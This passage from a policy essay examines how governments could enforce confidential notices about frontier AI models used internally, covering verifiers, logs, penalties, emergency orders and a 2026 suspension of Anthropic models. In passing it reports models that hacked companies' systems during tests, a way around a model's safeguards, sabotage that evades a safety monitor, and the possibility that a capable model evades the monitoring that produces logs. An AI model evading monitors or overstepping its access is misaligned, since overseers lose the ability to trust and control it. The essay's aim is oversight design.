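Besides its six-monthly reports, the verifier would have to report within seven days if it learned that an earlier finding no longer held. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. Each report would have to describe any material limits the company placed on the verifier's access. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a safety incident.

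Access to original records matters most when a notice is misleading but contains no false figure. Suppose Heron's monitor misses 18% of sabotage attempts. A test with 50 planted attempts would still show four or fewer misses about 4% of the time. If Northgate ran the test five times and reported only the best result, it would have about an 18% chance of reporting four or fewer misses. The reported score would be accurate, and only someone who saw all five results would know it was misleading.

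Even so, a six-monthly report or an annual audit would often come too late to influence a decision. Either could still uncover a violation afterwards, and that risk would give a company some reason to file.

### Who would do the checking

Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist. The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable to this shortage because the largest companies would need a verifier only after the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity to take them on, and the requirement could start up to a year after that. If no suitable firm applied, the assessments would never start. Khan suggests that the government could examine the roughly five frontier laboratories itself, perhaps sooner and more independently.

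*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have government examiners inspect every covered developer from the start, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. An incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination. If private verifiers later took on some of the work, companies would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer.

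The two proposals also differ on lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This might persuade firms to enter a risky new business, but it would also give them less reason to be careful. They would still have some reason, since a verifier could lose its licence if it missed serious weaknesses in a model. ARI would reduce the protection from lawsuits once the government relied mainly on private verifiers.

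Anthropic and OpenAI have promised something closer to permanent inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works in the building and uses the company's internal tools might notice a new model on the day it appears, when the next annual audit might still be ten months away.

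To expose a missing notice, embedded evaluators would need to be free to examine any model, including those nobody had asked them to evaluate, and to contact the government without the company's permission. A company that could end the arrangement at any time could also remove an evaluator who asked awkward questions. A statute could set the evaluators' terms, which a voluntary pledge leaves to the company.

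Permanent access does not guarantee that problems are fixed promptly either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Logs, chips and electricity

Access logs are the best evidence of a late notice, because they can show when staff outside the training team first used a model. Training records can show when the model was finished and whether the company later retrained it. Both kinds of record may be incomplete, because staff or a capable model may evade the monitoring that produces them.

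Logs are useful only if the company keeps them. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but it has no general rule about logs of internal use. If a company routinely deleted its logs after 90 days, an annual auditor could see only the last quarter of the year. Federal law already makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, but routine deletion would not count. ARI would require developers to keep internal records and penalise those that don't.

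Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not much about the models inside it. If each chip, with its cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, a training run on 20,000 chips would draw about 30 megawatts, a tenth of the power of a 300-megawatt site. Internal use might need far less. A model that processed 50 billion tokens a day, at 4 × 10^11 operations per token, would need 2 × 10^22 operations a day. If each chip averaged 10^14 operations per second, about 2,300 chips could do the work, using around 3.5 megawatts. That is just over 1% of the site's power, and someone reading the meter could not distinguish it from work for customers.

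A company's internal computing records are much more informative because they can link each job to a model and a team. ARI proposes that developers report every quarter the share of their computing used by AI systems doing research autonomously. An examiner could check that figure against the records. If a company reported a sharp rise but had filed no new notice, the examiner could ask what caused the rise. Cloud providers also have billing records for developers that rent chips, although some of the largest providers are also investors in those developers.

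### Incidents that become public

An incident can reveal a model that nobody was looking for, just as a downed cargo plane exposed the secret supply network in Nicaragua. In September 2026, CNA reported that, besides the Hugging Face break-in, outside researchers had identified incidents allegedly involving agents linked to OpenAI. Anthropic had disclosed that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

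The victim may not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI itself connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in and told Australian officials about the Medicare breach. A company that had deliberately failed to file a notice would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Incidents are also a skewed sample, because they mostly reveal models that cause visible trouble outside the company. A model that quietly helped design its successor, or helped an executive manipulate colleagues, might never be discovered this way.

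### Whether lying in a notice would be illegal

The FRONTIER Act's ban on knowingly false statements covers only the report that accompanies a model's release, so on its face it does not apply to the internal-use summaries. The ban also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

Other parts of the bill partly fill this gap. The bill would penalise false information in a developer's registration, but the registration does not list models. The largest developers would also face penalties for a material misrepresentation or omission in the report they must send to the Under Secretary after each assessment. That report could concern internal use, so a lie in it about an internal model might be punishable even if the same lie in a summary was not.

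Officials could also argue that a false summary is not "a summary of an assessment," so a company that sent one had failed to file. The argument is plausible, but the company would reply that Congress prohibited false statements in another document and chose not to extend that rule to the summary. Congress could settle the question with a short amendment.

The general federal law on false statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes the gap less serious. It is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal executive branch, even when not under oath. The law would cover a summary sent to the Under Secretary. Prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the lie was deliberate, so a civil rule in the bill would be easier to enforce.

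The federal statute usually would not apply to a summary sent only to California, but SB 53's broader ban on false statements would. If the FRONTIER Act displaced that ban, officials would lose a civil rule that applies to internal use and would have to rely more on the federal criminal law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also act against a company that misled consumers about the safety of its models. CNA notes that this could include concealing known security weaknesses. A confidential notice is not addressed to consumers, so this power would be poorly suited to punishing a lie in one. But an honest notice could help the FTC show that the company had told the public something different.

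A company that files nothing makes no statement that could be false. Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but generally only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it. In 2008 a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a former government official, because prosecutors had not identified such a duty. A notice law would create one, and could also require the chief executive to certify every year that the company had filed a notice for every covered model its staff had used. A company that hid a model would then have to lie about it in writing, and prosecutors could compare the signed statement with the logs.

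## What government could do to a private firm that does not file

Prosecutors could base a case on a false annual certificate only if Congress had the power to require one. Congress probably has that power, since courts have upheld most laws that make companies report to government in confidence. Making a rich company take the duty seriously is harder. Congress can refuse to fund a covert action, but the Boland Amendments showed that this achieves little once private money is available. The same limit would apply to an AI developer from the start, because it runs on private money.

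### Whether Congress may demand the information

The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and a company might argue that a model it never sells is not commerce. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). It let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole affected the national market. A model that writes the code for products sold in every state affects interstate commerce more obviously than homegrown marijuana does.

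A closer precedent is the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required millions of companies to give the Treasury the names of their real owners in confidence. A federal judge in Alabama held in 2024 that Congress had no power to demand this from companies merely because they existed. An appeals court reversed that decision in December 2025. AI developers would have a weaker case against a notice requirement than those companies had, because the notice would concern something they are doing.

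A carelessly drafted law could still fail to use all of this power. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The Supreme Court has read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", the phrase Congress uses when it wants to use its full power. A developer that kept a model inside one California building could argue that the bill does not cover it, though changing a few words would fix this.

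### Telling officials and telling the public

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws with some success. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may generally require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in its advertising. Courts are more suspicious when a law makes a company publish an opinion or a statement that amounts to a confession of guilt.

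A confidential notice should be easier to defend, because the company tells the public nothing. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to giving the SEC a list of its holdings. The federal appeals court in Washington held that reporting to the agency alone did not raise the concerns that forced public speech does.

The appeals court for California and other western states has been less accommodating. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and to give them to the state's Attorney General on request. California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the judges said this did not explain why the First Amendment should not apply to making companies write them. They held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional, objecting that it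 made businesses give opinions about harm and, in effect, censor what children see.

An AI notice has nothing to do with censoring content, so a court could distinguish the two. But the case does suggest that the opinions in a notice are the parts most open to legal challenge. In Northgate's invented filing, the number of staff with access and the date they got it are facts. The entries on remaining risk and the main safety argument are opinions, and they are what an official most wants to read. Congress could protect the factual items by stating that they remain compulsory if a court strikes down the others. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California.

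### Secrets, searches and the person who signs

Trade secrets are a kind of property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto complained that the Environmental Protection Agency had disclosed and used its pesticide data. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had no claim over data it had submitted knowing that the agency could do this, but might have one over data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality.

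The safest course is therefore to settle in advance who will read a notice and when it will become public. Even then, a court may strike down a law that lets the state publish too much. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that might protect health. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2002, even though the companies knew the state might publish what they filed. A law that keeps notices confidential, or requires sensitive details to be removed before publication, would be much less vulnerable.

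The ban on unreasonable searches restricts filing requirements less than inspections. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the FTC order salt producers to report on whether they were obeying an earlier order. The demand had to be within the agency's authority, reasonably clear and relevant. A two-page form about a model would easily meet that test, but an examiner's unannounced demand for access logs might not. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court held that police could not make hotel owners hand over their guest registers on the spot without a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The law could give developers that chance, as long as it required them to preserve the logs in the meantime.

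A company has no right against self-incrimination, but the person who signs its filing does. The Supreme Court held in 1927 that a bootlegger had to file a tax return because the duty applied to everyone with an income. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), it protected a gambler from having to register because the registration rules were aimed at people who were almost certainly breaking other laws. Training a frontier model is legal, so an ordinary notice is more like the tax return.

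A late notice is more awkward because, if filing late were a crime, the chief executive's signature would help convict him. Congress could avoid this problem by making lateness a civil violation and keeping criminal penalties for deliberate lies, or by promising not to use a late notice against the person who signed it. But a promise of that kind can undermine later prosecutions, as immunity did in the cases of North and Poindexter.

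### The reporting rule that never took effect

The federal government came close to requiring notices without a new law. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order the Commerce Department to collect information on the most powerful AI models. The Act, a Korean War statute, helps the government secure supplies for national defence and lets it question companies about their industries.

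In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. They would also have had to report very large computing clusters. Commerce would then have sent each company questions about its safety test results and how it protected its model weights, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

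Under Commerce's proposed rule, officials would have learned about some models before training began, earlier than under any of the state summaries, but not when staff started using a model or what for. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finalized the rule.

No court decided whether the rule was legal. Supporters could point out that Commerce had long used the Act to survey industries such as semiconductors. Critics replied that surveying what factories can produce differs from permanently supervising a technology, and that Congress had never voted for such supervision. The Supreme Court has become more receptive to such objections, since it now expects clear authority from Congress before an agency claims a major new power. The Act's maximum penalty for a wilful refusal, $10,000 and a year in prison, was also tiny for companies of this size, and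 most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it. A statute written for the purpose would be much more difficult to revoke, although it would also be harder to pass.

### Merger notification

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to a large deal must file confidential notices with the FTC and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before completing it. In 2026 the requirement generally applies to deals worth more than $133.9 million. Before the act, antitrust officials often learned of an illegal merger after the companies had combined. In one case the government spent 17 years undoing a gas company's purchase of a competitor.

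A company officer certifies the merger filing under penalty of perjury. The agencies may not publish it, except in legal proceedings, and it is exempt from public records requests. They can ask for more information, which extends the wait. To block a merger, they have to persuade a judge.

A company that completes a deal without filing, or takes control of the other business too early, faces a penalty for each day of the violation. The daily maximum has been $53,088 since the FTC's adjustment of January 2025. The statute also applies the penalty to officers and directors, though the agencies seldom pursue anyone merely for being an officer. They have usually forgiven a first failure to file if it was inadvertent and the company corrected it promptly.

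In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.7 million over claims that two of them had taken control of the third too early. XCL Resources and Verdun Oil were buying EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. According to the FTC, the buyers took over some of EP's decisions as soon as they had signed the deal, and had it stop work on new wells. This went on for 94 days. The penalty was about 0.4% of the deal's price, which is a weak deterrent, but the companies also had to accept supervision of their future deals.

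The system works reasonably well despite such modest fines, partly because a merger is hard to hide. Two companies, their lenders and several law firms know about it, and the parties normally announce it. An AI developer's staff, however, can start using a model without anyone outside the company knowing. A notice law could copy the form, the confidentiality and the daily penalty, but it would have to rely on audits and informants instead of publicity.

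The government can also sue over misleading filings under the merger rules. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued KKR, an investment firm, accusing it of altering some documents and omitting others in its filings for 16 deals. KKR denied wrongdoing and sued the government in return. The agencies could compare KKR's filings with its internal files, but they would have no filing to compare if a firm never reported a model.

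### Eight minutes of revenue

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to send a summary. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in about $124,000 a minute, so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. The $65 billion figure is unaudited, and a rate taken from a good month can overstate a year's revenue.

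The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and treats each day as a separate violation, so the maximum total rises by $1 million for each day a violation continues. The table applies several penalties to a company that uses a model for 42 days without filing, the same length of time that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview before publishing its system card. It includes the merger penalty rate only for comparison.

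| Penalty | Maximum for 42 days | Average cost if the chance of detection is 10% | If it is 50% | Maximum as time at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million once | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | 8 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, no registration, $10,000 a day | $420,000 | $42,000 | $210,000 | 3 minutes |
| Merger rate, $53,088 a day | $2.2 million | $220,000 | $1.1 million | 18 minutes |
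| FRONTIER Act, missing summary, $1 million a day | $42 million | $4.2 million | $21 million | 5 hours 40 minutes |

Comparing the penalty with revenue is slightly misleading, because a company doesn't give up its revenue by filing. The penalty should instead be compared with what the company gains by staying silent. Suppose silence saves it $50,000 a day in lawyers' time and awkward questions. A penalty of $1 million a day then outweighs the gain if the chance of detection is above 5%. But if filing would start a 30-day wait, and using the model during the wait is worth $2 million a day, even certain detection would not deter the company, since it would still gain $1 million a day after paying the penalty.

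The FRONTIER Act's penalty could probably enforce a requirement to file a short notice, but not a waiting period that cost the company much. Enforcing such a waiting period would require either a fine that rose with the value of the model or a court order to stop using it.

A single fine also gives a late company little reason to hurry, because waiting another month adds nothing to the fine. Under a daily penalty, that month could add $30 million. But federal law generally gives the government five years to seek a civil fine, and the Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that this period can run out before officials discover the violation. A company that hid a model for a year and then deleted it could be safe from a fine five years later. For hidden models, Congress could start the period when officials discover the violation.

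These fines are maximums, and a judge may impose much less. The FRONTIER Act would have the Attorney General sue for them, and would let any state attorney general who had chosen to receive reports do the same. Suing is slower than letting an agency impose fines itself, but it has been legally safer since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people accused of securities fraud could demand a jury trial before paying a civil penalty.

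### Bans, contracts and executives

The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration, and a company would find that ban much harder to ignore than a fine. The $10,000 daily penalty for breaking it seems small enough to treat almost as a fee, since Anthropic would earn that much in about five seconds. But the registration rule is in the same section as the reporting duties, and the Attorney General could ask a judge to order compliance with any of them. A company that defied the order would be in contempt of court, and a judge can raise the fines for contempt until the company complies.

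Because the registration does not list models, a developer could register properly and still hide one. Congress could close this gap by making registration valid only while the company has filed a notice for every covered model in use. But one missing notice might then halt an entire company, and a judge would be reluctant to enforce such a drastic penalty. Banning use of the unreported model until the company files would be more proportionate.

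Government could also block the public release of a model whose internal use the company did not report. This would be a powerful threat to a company that sells its models, because a month's delay to a flagship product could cost far more than any fine in the table. A company that planned to use the model only internally would lose nothing. Congress would also have to create the power. President Trump's order of June 2026 says that its voluntary testing framework does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but the May draft ruled that out, and the final order cut the longest review period from 90 days to 30.

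Government contracts are the nearest equivalent to Congress's control over the money for covert action. Agencies could refuse to buy from a developer that had not filed, but this threat works best on companies that need the government as a customer. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, or about 27 hours of the company's revenue at the 2026 rate. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and the company's revenue kept growing. Losing federal business would matter more if private contractors also had to drop the developer's models.

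Fines affect individuals differently from companies, since $1 million is a serious sum even for most senior executives, particularly if the law stops the company from reimbursing them. The FRONTIER Act would not fine individuals for a missing summary. Its criminal penalties, up to ten years in prison and $1 million for each violation, would apply only to people who wilfully break an emergency order or get someone else to break one.

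Congress could go further by adopting a rule from food and drug law, which holds some executives responsible for failures they did not know about. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250. Applied to notices, this rule would stop a chief executive from using the defense that nobody had told him about the model. Imprisoning someone for a clerk's mistake would be harsh, so a personal civil fine would fit better.

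### A Secretary's finding or a judge's order

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is its emergency order, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and must give the facts and main reasons. This written finding resembles a covert action finding, except that the official signs it to stop an activity rather than to start one.

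The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final one. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and a decision is due within 30 days. A provisional order expires after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

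An order would also cover altered copies of the model and, unless the order exempted them, later models trained largely on its outputs. This matters particularly for internal use, because a company might otherwise use the suspended model to train a successor and carry on with that. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional one. A mistaken order could therefore stop a model for more than six weeks before any judge considered the evidence. Even then, the court could overturn the order only if it was unlawful or the Secretary had acted arbitrarily.

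Anthropic has proposed letting a court decide whether to halt a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays an October 16, 2026 Politico report on a draft bill that the company's representatives had shown to members of Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the company told Bloomberg that the draft put into legal form a framework it had promoted since June, but would not say how many lawmakers had seen it.

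| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Harm required | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Sources of danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
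| Warning from outside checkers | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk | Within 72 hours of completing an assessment |
| Role of the courts | Review after a final order | Decision before the model has to stop |
| Other federal action | Barred if based on imminent catastrophic risk | Other agencies barred from suspending models |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The proposal covers fewer dangers and requires a court case, which takes longer than the signature the Act requires. Anthropic also has an interest in making itself harder to stop.

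Still, there is precedent for requiring a judge, since antitrust officials need one to block a merger. Judges can act within hours if necessary, and can issue a temporary order before the other side appears. A judge may know little about AI, and so may the Secretary, but the Secretary has technical staff to ask. The main advantage of a judge is that the President cannot dismiss one. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary stop a model for three days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

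Neither procedure would help much when a firm fails to file a notice. Both require evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which officials will not have if they have never heard of the model. Failing to file is not itself a ground for an emergency order, however long it lasts. The ordinary court order to comply is a better remedy, because the government would only have to prove that the firm was using the model and had not filed the notice.

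### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Developers have a practical reason to fear telling the government too much. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationalities, it shut both models down for everyone that night. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

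Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which it claimed other public models could also find. But David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

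Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis at least plausible. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, and Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical after Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries but applied to foreigners from every country. A customer who queries the model never receives its weights or code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules also do not treat software as released to a foreigner merely because an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code, which weakens a possible government argument that a rival could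 copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions.

Export controls are a better legal fit for internal use than for public use, because employees may handle the model's weights directly, and Rozenshtein regards weights as the clearest example of controlled technology. Commerce could have a fairly strong case for barring foreign staff from the weights of an unreleased model. But it would have to know about the model first, and American staff could keep using it. The company might also lose researchers it needed to fix the problem.

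The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The models had been unavailable for nearly three weeks. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the company's promises, including one to look for security risks and deal with them, as the reason for lifting the controls.

### Whether openness made Anthropic a target

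The suspension is an imperfect test of whether companies suffer for disclosing. Anthropic had been open with the government, which spent weeks helping to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this cooperation did not prevent the suspension. Still, nothing in the public accounts suggests that the government based the order on what Anthropic had told it. The warning came from another company, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Anthropic could not have prevented that warning by withholding information from the government, because Fable was on public sale.

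Earlier contact with officials may still have made the company's position worse. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reports that the administration had already tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. Officials can object in advance only if they have notice, and they may be less patient with a company that goes ahead despite their objection.

The government did not stop other developers that were open with it. Forlini reports that OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model that month. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. An executive could reasonably conclude that a company's relations with the administration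 mattered as much as the danger of its model.

That fear could easily outweigh a fine. Suppose a 19-day suspension costs a company a tenth of its revenue for that period, or about $340 million at Anthropic's reported rate. If filing a notice carries a 2% chance of provoking a suspension, the expected cost of filing is $6.8 million. The expected fine for 42 days of silence, with a 10% chance of detection, is $4.2 million, so a company that considered only money would stay silent. If the risk of suspension fell to 1%, the expected cost of filing would be $3.4 million, less than the expected fine. The percentages are invented, but they show that making the government's reaction more predictable can improve compliance as much as raising the fine.

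Congress would do better to control how officials act on what they learn from a notice than to forbid them to act on it, because there would be little point in sending a notice they couldn't act on. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, a hearing and a report to Congress, all of which were missing or incomplete in June. Since the bill allows restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, a company could ask a court to block any order that avoided it.

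An official could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. The June letter relied on export law and military intelligence, and Commerce could send the same letter again without mentioning a catastrophe. To reassure developers, the rule would have to cover any order that stopped a model on safety or security grounds, whatever statute the government cited. Anthropic's draft seems closer to this, since it reportedly bars every other agency from suspending a model. But a ban that broad could prevent the government from acting quickly if a foreign spy inside a company were using an unreleased model, a case where export controls make sense.
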